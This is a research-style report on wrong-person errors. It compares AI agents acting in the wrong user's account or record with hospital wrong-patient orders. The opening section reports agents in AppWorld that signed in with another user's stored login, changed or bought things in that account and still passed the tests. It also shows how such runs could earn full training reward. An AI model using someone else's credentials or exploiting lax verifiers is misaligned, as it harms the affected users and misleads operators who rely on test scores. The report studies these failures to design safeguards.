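Most runs that used the wrong account failed AppWorld's official check, but 29 runs by DeepSeek, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 passed. So and colleagues had full logs for 28 of them. The agent wrote data while signed in as the other user in 20 of these runs and changed that user's account in 19.

In one of these runs, a user called Andrew asked for a pair of gift-wrapped earbuds. The agent's memory contained Katie's Amazon login, with a tag at the end naming her as the owner. DeepSeek signed in as Katie and bought the earbuds with her saved card. It sent them to her address, and the run passed all nine tests.

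Such tests check for the requested change and can miss other changes. Abrich (2026) examined this weakness in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* by editing correct runs. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid for a work dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice, and the run still passed. The tests accepted all six such duplicates in two groups of tasks, but rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. Abrich did not try changes to another user's account, but the earbuds order shows a similar gap because the tests found a suitable order and did not reject it for being Katie's.

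Developers can also use the same tests to reward agents during training. Abrich calculates that three published training methods would give a run with the duplicate payment request the same reward as a correct run. A run that passes while acting in a stranger's account would presumably also earn full reward, so training would not discourage it.

Hidden failures are common in other tests too, although they do not always concern identity. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reviewed runs on τ-bench by three models and found that 27 to 78% of the reported successes contained a hidden violation, such as breaking a company rule or misreporting a policy. All three models had perfect scores for acting in the account that matched the authenticated session, which agrees with So and colleagues' result on τ-bench.

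A falling score doesn't reliably indicate misuse either. With the unlabelled record, DeepSeek's successes in the stress test fell from 30 to 11 out of 35. An operator who saw only those numbers might conclude that the agent had become less capable, and would have no reason to suspect that it was working in strangers' accounts.

To catch these errors, a test needs data for several users and has to compare all their accounts before and after each run. Abrich's repair for the duplicates was to count the new records, which rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones. Comparing accounts will still miss an agent that only reads someone's mail, so the test should also record whose login the agent used for each call.

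## Telling similar people and records apart

An agent can know who is asking, use the right notes and sign in with the right account, and still open the wrong chart. When Ana Ruiz asked to renew her blood-pressure tablets, the search returned both her record and Anna's, and the assistant picked Anna's. Hospitals have tried to prevent this mistake by making records easier to tell apart, mainly with distinctive names for newborns and photographs of older patients.

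### Newborns with nearly the same name

Newborns need an identification wristband immediately, so hospitals often register them under temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson". *Effect of an Alternative Newborn Naming Strategy on Wrong-Patient Errors* (2020) cites a survey in which nearly 82% of US neonatal intensive care units used such names. A unit can therefore have many patients with the same first name and similar birth dates. Their record numbers may differ by only one digit, because many hospitals number records in sequence.

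In *Use of temporary names for newborns and associated risks* (2015), Adelman's group added the mother's first name to newborns' temporary names, so that "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson", and compared retract-and-reorder events before and after. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the study was done in a 50-bed NICU, where twins became "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl". Lincoln Daily News reports that the rate fell from 59.5 to 37.9 events per 100,000 orders, which works out to about 94 events before the change and 54 after it. The odds of an event fell by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 58%.

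The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required distinct identification of newborns since January 2019. Its *Two Patient Identifiers* explains that hospitals may use any naming format that reliably identifies the baby.

The format matters because software may cut names short. At three hospitals in the 2020 study, the top of the record had room for about 17 characters, so "Washington, Marthasboy" appeared as "Washington, Marth", which could be read as the mother's name. The hospitals switched to "Washington, BoyMartha", and events fell from 39.4 to 20.1 per 10,000 orders. But the rate had already been falling, and the researchers found no significant effect after allowing for that trend. There were only 85 events, 53 of them from two clinicians, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall to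 the new names. The 2015 study used that kind of comparison, so its 36% may include the effects of other changes.

Distinct names are much less effective at preventing mix-ups between siblings. Healio's *Patient order errors in NICUs more common for twins, multiple births* (2019) describes a study of 10,819 babies in six New York NICUs that used the new names. Twins and other multiples had 66 mix-ups per 100,000 orders, compared with 41.7 for single babies. Of those 66, 36.1 were with unrelated babies and 29.9 were between siblings.

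Medical Xpress' *More wrong-patient orders in NICU versus non-NICU ped units* (2017) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which adding distinct names to another safeguard lowered a NICU's rate of wrong-patient orders from 60.2 to 45.6. The updated version of the Joint Commission's *Temporary names put newborns at risk* (2015) notes that this further improvement occurred only among single babies. Twins' names, such as "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl", still differ by just one character.

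Temporary names can also separate patients from their earlier records. *Evaluating patient data quality in South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service* found that 22% of laboratory records under temporary baby names were linked to another record, compared with 41% of those under given names. Each patient should therefore have a permanent record number as well as a distinctive name, so that their records stay linked when the name changes.

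### Photographs

A photograph can distinguish two people with the same name and stay on the screen without interrupting anyone. In an early study, reported wrong-patient orders fell from 12 to 3 a year after a hospital introduced photographs. However, Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors* notes that the study was small and relied on voluntary reports.

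Two larger studies used the retract-and-reorder query. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied adults in a Boston emergency department. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, studied inpatients at three children's hospitals. Both compared orders for patients with a photograph in their record to orders for patients without one.

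| | Salmasian and colleagues | Rzewnicki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2.56 million orders | 3.41 million order sessions |
| Share with a photograph | 23% | 17% |
| Events per 100,000 without a photograph | 186 | 30 |
| Events per 100,000 with a photograph | 133 | 16 |
| Reduction in odds before adjustment | 28% | 48% |
| Reduction in odds after adjustment | 43% | 40% |

These results are associations, and patients with photographs differed from the others in ways that also affect errors. In Boston, staff photographed the sickest patients less often, and those patients had fewer wrong-patient orders anyway, so the raw comparison made photographs look less useful than they may be. At the children's hospitals, patients in cardiac and intensive care were less likely to have a photograph and had more errors, which made photographs look more useful.

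Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them. A quiet shift, for example, might give staff time both to take a photograph and to order carefully. Age may also be a problem, because the children's hospitals did not photograph babies under six months and the analysis assumed that each extra year of age changes the odds by the same proportion. If the youngest babies are especially easy to confuse, as the NICU studies suggest, some of their higher risk could look like an effect of missing photographs.

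Rzewnicki and colleagues also found that the overall rate fell by 24%, from 31.9 to 24.3 events per 100,000 sessions, after all three hospitals began taking photographs. Photographs probably don't explain the whole fall. If sessions were spread evenly over the study, at most about a third of those after that point had a photograph. A 40% lower rate in a third of sessions would reduce the overall rate by only about 13%.

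A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides which clinicians see photographs. Trial NCT03626766 assigned clinicians to one of four displays: no photograph, a photograph in the banner at the top of the record, a photograph in an alert prompting them to verify the patient, or photographs in both places. The registration, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces, lists 10,426 participants. The trial began in November 2021, and the registry posted results in March 2025. As of early December 2026, no journal article appears to have followed.

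*Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a trial with the same lead investigator and the same four groups. According to the summary, all three ways of showing photographs significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner and the alert did not differ significantly, and adding the alert to the banner brought only a small, non-significant gain. The summary gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

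The trial's retract-and-reorder count may understate that benefit. A photograph in the banner stays visible after signing, so it may help clinicians catch more of their own errors, which would raise the count.

Photographs are unlikely to work for newborns, according to Syfrah's entry for another trial, so the researchers are testing pictographs, which combine symbols with the baby's name and a coloured border showing the baby's sex. According to Decentrialz, that trial was still recruiting in March 2026.

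### How an agent picks from a list

An agent typically finds a patient's record in three steps:

1. The model writes a search, such as "Ruiz".
2. The software returns matching records in some order, and may leave out all but the first few.
3. The model chooses one and copies its record number into the next call, such as an order for tablets.

A list of search results always has a first entry, even when there is no good reason to rank one record above another. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) tested how this affects searches of an agent's memory. In each test, *K* notes named the same entity and differed only in their answers, just one of which was correct. Keyword search could not tell the notes apart, so it ranked the correct one first with probability 1/*K*.

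Deng then added a search by meaning, which helped only modestly. With four notes, the largest model tested ranked the right one first about 34% to 45% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 25% expected by chance. With sixteen, it did so about 12% to 20% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so a wrong note still usually came first. The notes were about things like software tools and preferences, not patients, but the questions named only the entity and the topic, much like a request to "renew Ms Ruiz's tablets".

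The order of results matters because a model may simply take the first, as earlier models often did in Zhao and colleagues' retail simulation.

When record numbers are similar, the model can also pick the right person but copy the wrong number. Some hospitals add a *check digit*, calculated from the other digits, so that a single mistyped digit produces an invalid number. Suppose Ana's record is 20416 and Anna's is 20417. With the formula used for credit cards, they become 204164 and 204172, which differ in two digits instead of one. Weatherford and colleagues list check digits among the US safety guide's recommendations, with a "medium" rating. A check digit can't catch an agent that copies Anna's whole number instead of Ana's.

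### What can take the place of a face

Distinct labels should work for agents because models read labels as text, and showing owners' names next to stored passwords has already greatly reduced misuse. The newborn studies suggest that the software should give the agent the whole name, since a shortened one can make a baby's record look like its mother's. They also suggest that the label should distinguish the people most likely to be confused, such as twins or a parent and child with the same name. A birth date is enough to distinguish most patients, but twins usually share one.

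However, a label helps only if the agent knows which person the request is about. A doctor who clicks on the wrong Ruiz usually knows which woman is the patient, so a clearer list helps the doctor find her record. But if a nurse types only "Ms Ruiz", the agent may have two distinct records and no basis for choosing between them.

Photographs depend even more on what the clinician already knows. A photograph in the banner helps because the clinician can notice that it doesn't match the patient they remember. An agent that has never seen Ana can't make that comparison, so a photograph of Anna would look just as plausible to it, even if it can process images.

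The agent needs another fact about the intended person to tell the records apart, such as the phone number the text came from, a date of birth, or today's appointment. The request itself may also help. If only Ana has a prescription for blood-pressure tablets, only her record fits a request to renew them. This clue fails if the same tablets were mistakenly entered in Anna's chart earlier.

The fact also has to differ between the candidates, which the postcode in Zhao and colleagues' simulation did not.

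The software could imitate the banner by including the patient's full name and date of birth in every search result and every confirmation of an action. This is easy to add and might help an agent that has switched patients by mistake. But the photograph trial is weak evidence for it, because an agent with no information about which Ms Ruiz the nurse meant can't detect an error from Anna's date of birth.

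### Stopping when more than one record fits

When the available facts do not identify one person, the agent should ask. Let *F* be the facts known about the intended person, and *M*(*F*) the set of records that fit them. The rule is:

- If *M*(*F*) contains one record, continue.
- If it contains several, stop and ask for a fact that separates them.
- If it contains none, report this and ask for a correction, without quietly switching to a looser search.

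The search should include similar spellings. An exact search for "Ana Ruiz" returns one record, but the nurse may have misspelled "Anna". The software should count the matches itself and report the full number, even if it shows only some of them. It should also block the order until one record remains, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model stopping.

The agent should ask an open question, such as "What is the patient's date of birth?" Asking a patient "Are you Ana, born in 1985, or Anna, born in 1962?" reveals another patient's details and makes it easy to pick the wrong one.

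For hospitals, the US guide recommends a similar safeguard, a warning when a search returns several patients with the same or similar names. Weatherford and colleagues report that this recommendation is rated "medium", which means it rests on common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm. Photographs are rated higher, as "strong", which requires studies showing an improvement. The case for stopping an agent therefore rests less on clinical results than on the logic that a guess between two records that fit equally well will be wrong half the time.

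The main drawback is delay. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 400 requests a day, 3% of them fit two records, and people take an average of 20 minutes to answer a question. The rule delays 12 requests by 20 minutes each, an average of 36 seconds across all 400. If the agent guessed instead, it would choose the wrong person about six times a day.

More generally, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *D*,

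where *p* is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *L* is the harm from acting on the wrong record, and *D* is the harm from waiting. For a routine renewal, *D* is usually small. In an emergency it may be very large, but *L* may be too, as in the case where staff followed another patient's "do not resuscitate" order. There the agent should immediately tell the care team that it can't identify the record, and let someone at the bedside settle it.

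The delay will also be longer for patients with common names, because they will have to answer more questions. The clinic can reduce this burden by first using information it already has, such as the patient's authenticated session, and by asking questions at the start of a conversation instead of just before an order.

The rule cannot help when the search finds only the wrong person, as in the kidney case. Even with a single match, the agent should compare the record with a fact it did not use in the search.

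## Interruptions and several people's work open at once

A doctor can open Ana Ruiz's chart, check her date of birth and still place her order for another patient, Anna, because somebody asked about Anna in between. Hospitals have tried to prevent this by limiting how many records a clinician can have open and by discouraging interruptions. Agents can also have several people's work open at once, but the resulting errors are only partly the same.

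### How an interruption leads to the wrong chart

Suppose Dr Patel is at the clinic's computer on a busy morning:

1. Patel opens Ana's chart to order a blood test.
2. A nurse asks for Anna's latest potassium result. Patel opens Anna's chart and reads it out.
3. Patel goes back to ordering. Anna's chart is still on the screen, and its order form looks just like Ana's.
4. Patel orders the blood test for Anna.

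During the second step, Patel has to keep the unfinished order in working memory, the information a person is holding in mind at the moment. Answering the nurse's question also uses working memory, so Patel can forget part of the order. If Patel then remembers the test but not the patient, Patel will take the name from the screen, which shows the wrong patient. Weatherford and colleagues describe research from 2013 that attributed most wrong-patient orders to interruptions. Clinicians reported that they had switched records to deal with an interruption and then placed orders without switching back. Because they were explaining their own errors afterward, their reports are better evidence that interruptions can cause wrong-patient orders in this way than that interruptions cause most of them.

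Interruptions are easily confused with multitasking and workload. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, define an interruption as an outside event that makes a doctor change tasks. Multitasking is doing two tasks in parallel, such as typing while answering a question. Workload is the amount of work there is, which they measured as the ratio of patients to doctors, weighted by urgency. A doctor may be interrupted constantly or never, whether they have two patients or many.

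### What happens to interrupted clinicians

Johanna Westbrook's group first studied nurses, observing 98 of them at two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medicine. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010) reports that nurses were interrupted during 53.1% of these doses. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four.

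In the raw figures, nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of uninterrupted administrations and 38.9% of those with three interruptions. But the share across all interrupted administrations works out to 24.7%, so one or two interruptions made no visible difference. Some drugs also take longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions and more steps to get wrong.

The 2018 study followed 36 emergency doctors for 120 hours. Of these, 28 wrote a total of 239 drug and fluid orders, which a pharmacist checked without knowing when the doctors had been interrupted. The table shows the change in error rate as a ratio, where 1 means no change, with 95% confidence intervals.

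| While prescribing, the doctor was | Clinical errors | Legal or procedural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 2.82 (1.23–6.49) | 1.08 (0.77–1.51) |
| Multitasking | 1.91 (0.79–4.65) | 1.86 (1.35–2.56) |

In one clinical error, a doctor prescribed an anti-nausea drug that was unsuitable because the patient had Parkinson's disease. Procedural errors included using unapproved abbreviations. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions affect choosing the drug, which is the harder part of the task, more than writing the prescription, which is semi-automatic. Workload had no detectable effect. Doctors made about 19% fewer errors for every ten additional points they scored on a 75-point test of working memory, which is consistent with interruptions causing errors by disrupting memory.

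The study is too small to support fine distinctions. It found only 27 clinical errors, and its model estimated the most junior doctors' clinical error rate at 56 times the consultants', with an interval from 4 to 761. The two ratios for multitasking are also nearly equal, which gives little reason to think that multitasking affects only paperwork. The doctors wrote on paper charts, so they could not have stayed on the wrong screen.

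Two studies from St. Louis counted wrong-patient orders with the retract-and-reorder query. *Effect of clinician attention switching on workload and wrong-patient errors* (Lou, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used click records from four surgical intensive care units to count how often clinicians switched between patients' charts. Among 71 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, an increase from 4.0 to 8.6 switches per 100 actions was associated with a 28% higher rate of wrong-patient errors (95% confidence interval 4 to 55%). The analysis adjusted for the number of patients and orders, so a heavier load does not easily explain the difference. The records did not show why clinicians switched, and there were only 116 errors.

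The later study, *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* (Lou, Lew and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,239 clinicians at 14 hospitals and compared days by the number of text messages each clinician sent and received. The odds of a wrong-patient order were 10% higher on a day with 61 messages than on a day with none (95% confidence interval 1 to 20%). The increase was 20% for senior doctors, but trainees, who handled the most messages, showed no increase. Patient load again made no detectable difference. Messages may interrupt people, since clinicians typically answer within about two minutes, but they may also be more common on difficult days. Xia (2025) found that clinicians who carried on more message conversations at once also switched between patients more.

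Interruptions do not impair every task. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which they had no demonstrable effect on doctors' diagnoses. Direct evidence about errors in emergency departments is scarce. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, only one of which measured errors in a task.

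### The trial of one open record or four

If clinicians place orders in the wrong patient's record because another one is open, limiting them to one open record at a time should help. US safety guidance recommended this limit based on expert opinion. Jason Adelman's group tested it at Montefiore in New York between October 2015 and April 2017. According to MedPath's *Risk of Wrong-Patient Errors With Multiple Records Open*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, a programmer gave each clinician a random number. Clinicians with odd numbers could open one record at a time, and those with even numbers could open up to four.

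The trial randomised 3,356 clinicians, 1,669 of them to the one-record limit. Together, the clinicians placed about 12.1 million orders for 543,490 patients in 4.5 million order sessions. The next table shows how many sessions per 100,000 contained a wrong-patient order.

| Setting | One record | Up to four | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sessions in the four-record group with only one open |
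|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89–1.11) | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70–1.28) | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) | 66.2% |

The limit made no clear difference anywhere. But the last column shows that clinicians who could open four records completed two thirds of their sessions with just one. In those sessions the two groups were working in the same way, which would have made any harm from extra open records harder to detect.

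A rough calculation shows by how much. Let *s* be the share of sessions in the four-record group with several records open, and suppose that having several open multiplies the risk of an error by *r*. If the sessions are otherwise alike, then

rate with up to four records ÷ rate with one ≈ 1 + *s*(*r* − 1).

In emergency departments, *s* was 0.655. If having several records open doubled the risk, the rate would have risen from about 158 to 261, but it was 161. The confidence interval allows the four-record rate to be at most about 1.2 times the other, so *r* could be as high as about 1.3. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect in emergency departments, but it doesn't rule out a 30% increase. For outpatient clinics, *r* could be as high as 3.6 by the same calculation, because clinicians there seldom opened a second record.

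The trial also excluded clinicians whose work required more than one record at a time. A limit might have changed the most for them, but it would also have been the least practical for them.

Within the four-record group, errors did become more common as more records were open. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, an interview with Adelman, explains that this association largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the setting. Outpatient clinicians tended to open one record and made few errors, while hospital and emergency staff opened several and made more. Adelman suspects that having several records open is a sign of a busy environment with many interruptions, and that the environment causes the errors. AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable* reports that error rates were highest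 in critical care and obstetrics, where clinicians look after several patients at once.

Other hospitals got similar results with weaker designs. *Effect of number of open charts on intercepted wrong-patient medication orders* (Kannampallil, Manning and colleagues, 2018) studied an emergency department that lowered its limit from four open charts to two and later raised it again. Errors did not change significantly either time. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* (2020) also reports no significant improvement in 13 emergency departments that went from four charts to two, though each additional patient per clinician raised the odds of an error by 1.9%. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between limiting the number of open records in a tele-critical care* (2021) summarises another null result, from a remote intensive-care service.

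ACEP Now's *Limiting EMR Chart Access May Not Reduce Error Rates* offers a simple explanation: limiting open charts doesn't limit how many patients a clinician is caring for. When Patel closes Ana's chart to answer the nurse, Patel still has to remember Ana's unfinished order and can forget it just as before. The limit may even remove a useful reminder, because Ana's chart is no longer open in another tab.

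The limit also created new risks. Weatherford et al. report that some clinicians got around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. A borrowed login puts the wrong person's name and permissions on an order, so the limit encouraged a different kind of misbinding from the one it was meant to prevent. The US guide has now dropped the recommendation.

### Preventing interruptions or recovering from them

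Some hospitals try to prevent interruptions with quiet zones for preparing drugs or vests marked "do not interrupt". *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* describes a cluster-randomised trial of the vests. Interruptions occurred in 15.0% of observed drug administrations in the vest group and 20.8% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. The baseline rates were 13.4% and 23.8%, so the vest group's rate rose slightly while the control group's fell. Errors were no less common in the vest group, at 7.1% of administrations compared with 6.2% in the control group.

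The vests did not clearly reduce interruptions, so the trial does not show whether fewer interruptions would mean fewer errors. Many interruptions are also necessary, such as when a nurse calls a doctor away from a routine order to help a patient who has stopped breathing. Westbrook and colleagues warn that blanket bans on interruptions can be unsafe.

Helping people recover from interruptions may be more practical. In a simulated chemotherapy clinic, researchers interrupted nurses before and after introducing safeguards designed with staff. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports that the share of nurses who made errors fell from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19 for checking syringe volumes, and from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19 for programming pumps. These are large improvements, but more than half of the nurses still made errors on each task.

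Lou, Lew and colleagues also suggest that software could hold messages until a natural break, such as when a clinician signs an order or closes a chart. They suggest it could also leave a cue about the paused task, like a sticky note, so that the clinician does not have to reconstruct the task from memory.

### What corresponds to an interruption in an agent

An agent's memory of a request does not fade as Patel's does. As long as "order a blood test for Ana" stays in the context window, the text is the same after fifty messages about Anna as it was before them, so a quiet zone would not help the agent remember it. But the agent can still order the test for Anna by mistake, and how this is likely to happen depends on how the software handles the two requests.

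The software may put two people's requests in one context. Suppose a nurse asks for Ana's blood test, a doctor asks about Anna's potassium, and the nurse then writes "go ahead". Every time the agent acts, the model has to work out which patient the instruction concerns, and it could copy the wrong patient's details because both are in the context. In Yang and colleagues' Muses-Bench, models scheduled meetings and served authorised people better when only one person spoke to them, which is some evidence that keeping track of several people is hard.

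These tests varied how many people spoke to the agent, which is similar to interruption but not the same. None of them interrupted the agent partway through an action to check whose record it resumed in. The results suggest that several people's requests interfere with one another, but they do not show how often the agent acts for the wrong person.

Summarization is a closer parallel to forgetting. When a long task outgrows the context window, the software may replace the earlier text with a shorter version written by a model. Suppose a nurse asked for a blood test for Ana Ruiz, record 20416, and the summary contains only "blood test for Ms Ruiz still to be ordered". If the agent last looked at Anna's chart, her record number may be the only one left in the context. Like Patel, the agent then still has the task but has lost track of which patient it is for, and the wrong chart is open.

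Two earlier experiments suggest this is a realistic danger. Zhan and colleagues found that models writing memory notes often left out where a claim came from, and So and colleagues found that agents misused other people's logins more often when the task did not include the requester's details. Neither experiment tested a summary made mid-task. The remedy takes little work. The software can keep the requester, the subject's record number and the pending action in a separate record, then insert that record unchanged whenever the task resumes. This works like the sticky note for clinicians but should be more dependable, because the software can show it to the model every time.

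Parallel jobs can go wrong even if nothing is forgotten. Suppose the clinic's order software remembers one "current patient" for the agent's account:

| Time | Job for the nurse | Job for the doctor | Current patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | Opens Ana's chart | – | Ana |
| 10:00:02 | Prepares a blood test | Opens Anna's chart | Anna |
| 10:00:03 | Signs the order | Reads the potassium result | Anna |

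The blood test goes to Anna, the wrong patient, although both jobs ran correctly and neither context contained the other patient's name. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which job acts last. More careful reasoning by the model can't prevent it. The order tool should require the record number in every call, so that no other job can change the target.

If the software cannot be changed, the jobs can be queued so that each finishes before the next begins. This resembles a quiet zone, but a queue stops one job from overwriting what another is using, whereas a quiet zone is meant to stop a person from losing their place. Unlike a vest, a queue can be enforced completely, as long as urgent requests have another way through.

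### One context per user

The most direct remedy for interleaved requests is to give each user a separate context. One copy of the model starts the nurse's task with only the nurse's messages, and a second copy handles the doctor's. This removes much more information than the one-record limit that failed in the trial. A clinician still remembers Anna after closing her chart, but a model keeps nothing between sessions. If the software supplies no text about Anna, the model has no allergy or record number of hers to copy by mistake.

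So the null result from New York is weak evidence against giving agents separate contexts. The trial tested whether hiding a record helps a person who is still caring for both patients, whereas separate contexts can remove the second patient from an agent's task altogether.

This holds only if the contexts share no state. Two contexts that search the same memory can each retrieve notes from the other's user. The two jobs in the example above had separate contexts but shared a current patient. Separate contexts also don't resolve a request that was ambiguous from the start.

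For a clinic, one context per user is also too coarse. A nurse may ask about six patients in a morning, which would put information about all six in the same context. The software should start a new context when the patient changes, so that each contains one requester and one patient. When the nurse moves from Ana to Anna, the agent can carry over the nurse's preferences, such as how to format a note, but none of Ana's results.

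Some tasks need more than one person's information. A midwife may need the mother's blood group while ordering a test for the baby, and an agent arranging a meeting must compare several calendars. Separate agents can miss information they need, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' workplace scenarios. A reasonable compromise is to pass on only the fact required for the task, labelled with the person it concerns, so the midwife's agent would receive "mother's blood group: O negative" rather than the mother's whole chart.

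The workarounds in hospitals suggest that if separation makes ordinary work too slow, a nurse may paste part of Anna's chart into the conversation about Ana, which puts both patients back in one context without labels. An operator should watch for this and provide an approved way to bring in a second record.

Separating contexts can also remove legitimate users whose presence helped remind the model of the access rules, as may have happened with GPT-5.2 in Muses-Bench. Each context therefore needs its own copy of the rules, and the software should enforce them without relying on the model.

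### Testing the remedy on agents

An operator could compare shared and separate contexts in a randomised test. The New York trial shows why the test should record how many people's information was in the context at each action. Otherwise, a null result could mean only that agents in the shared group rarely had two people's work open.

Such a test needs many more actions when only some contexts in the shared group mix two people's work. Suppose separate contexts produce 29 wrong-person actions per 100,000 and mixing doubles the rate to 58, roughly the rate for Montefiore's clinicians. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, the test needs about 81,000 actions per group if every context in the shared group is mixed, and about 570,000 if only a third are.

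In a simulation, the operator can avoid this by interleaving every run. It can also interrupt each task at a chosen point, such as just after the agent opens a chart or just before it signs an order, and force a summary in half the runs. Because the simulation specifies the right patient, the operator can count errors from the final records, including those the agent never notices. Some people in the simulation should have similar names, since an agent that never confuses Ana Ruiz with Ben Carter may still confuse her with someone named Anna.

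## Asking for confirmation: two identifiers, alerts and re-entry

Before giving an injection, a nurse asks the patient for her full name and date of birth and compares her answers with the label on the syringe. Hospitals require this check at the bedside, and some have built versions of it into their ordering software. Many AI agents also ask a person to approve an action before they take it. How well such a check works depends largely on where the confirming facts come from.

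### The two-identifier rule

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require a hospital to have a process for correctly identifying patients when it provides care, treatment and services. The process must include "using at least two patient identifiers", and neither a room number nor a physical location counts as one. The current wording of this requirement took effect in January 2026.

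Acceptable identifiers include a name, a date of birth, a telephone number, an assigned number such as a medical record number, or another fact specific to the person. The Joint Commission counts the information printed on an armband as an identifier, but not the armband itself. In nursing homes, a carer who knows a resident may also count the resident's face as one of the two identifiers after the first encounter, according to the 2026 edition of the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* for those homes.

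The 2025 hospital edition of the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* states that the two-identifier rule is meant to identify the person for whom the treatment is intended and to match the treatment to that person. A nurse who confirms that the woman in the chair is Ana and then picks up Anna's syringe has done only the first. The trade article *How likely are staff to misidentify patients* explains that the same two identifiers must therefore be on the drug, blood or specimen as well as on the patient.

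There is little direct evidence that the rule reduces errors. The Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care*, a brief on the 2026 goal, cites ten works, none of which studies the two-identifier rule. A trial would be hard to run now because every accredited hospital has to follow the rule. Weatherford and colleagues describe manual checking at the bedside as error-prone and note that staff sometimes skip it. The best evidence comes from studies of software that forces a similar check before an order.

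### Clicking and typing

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, ran a randomised trial of two such checks from December 2010 to June 2011. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 order sessions, and they counted errors with the retract-and-reorder query.

| Group | What the clinician did before ordering | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
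|---|---|---|
| No alert | Nothing extra | 1 |
| One-click confirmation | Saw the patient's name, gender and age, and clicked once | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Re-entry | Typed the patient's initials, gender and age to unlock the order screen | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) |

Because these errors are rare, the odds ratios nearly equal the ratios of error rates. If clinicians without an alert made 1,000 flagged errors, those who clicked would make about 840 over the same number of sessions, and those who typed about 600. Dividing 0.60 by 0.84 gives 0.71, so typing reduced the odds of an error by 29% compared with clicking.

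A clinician can click to confirm without reading anything, but to type "AR, female, 41", they have to remember those details or look them up. Details typed from memory of the intended patient will not match the wrong record. But the clinician may instead copy them from the screen, in which case they will match whatever record is open. The software cannot distinguish copying from recall, and copying may be one reason why typing left 60% of the errors in place.

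The choice of details matters too. Ana and Anna Ruiz have the same initials and gender, so only their ages would expose a mix-up.

Typing also added 6.6 seconds to a session in this trial, and some of the benefit may come from the pause itself. The trial did not separate the effect of the pause from that of typing, but a study in emergency departments suggests that a pause can help without any typing.

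### Forced checks in emergency departments

Green and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a box that asked doctors to verify the patient and would not close for 2.5 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders in the five New York emergency departments studied fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The 30% fall held up when the researchers compared these departments with inpatient wards over the same period. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its starting point, so most of the benefit lasted even after doctors had seen the box many times.

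Doctors kept the box open for 4.2 seconds on average, which added up to 2.1 minutes a shift. Because errors are rare, preventing one took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, and doctors would have corrected most of the errors counted on their own. In the imaging study described earlier, about 2% of wrong-patient orders reached the patient. If the same share applied here, and the box prevented those errors as well as it prevented the ones doctors would have corrected, stopping one error from reaching a patient would take roughly 75 hours. That may be worthwhile for a wrong dose of a blood thinner, but not for a duplicate vitamin test.

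*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a smaller study, an eight-week pilot at a hospital in the Bronx where doctors had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. If the entry didn't match, a second box appeared in case the doctor had mistyped, and a second mismatch stopped the order. Flagged events fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week.

The pilot had no control group, and the numbers are small. If the baseline also covered eight weeks, events fell from 49 to 32, which could just about be due to chance. Flagged events elsewhere in the health system must have risen, because the department's share of the total fell from 37% to 19%, and the 35% fall in its own events would have lowered that share only to about 28%.

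Some doctors told the researchers that they realised they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* also notes that doctors in Green's study backed out of about 5 in 1,000 order sessions because they had selected the wrong patient. Wrong-patient orders fell by much less, 0.6 per 1,000 orders. The units differ, but the gap suggests that doctors would either have noticed many of these wrong charts before signing anyway or never have noticed them. The query could not have counted the ones they never noticed.

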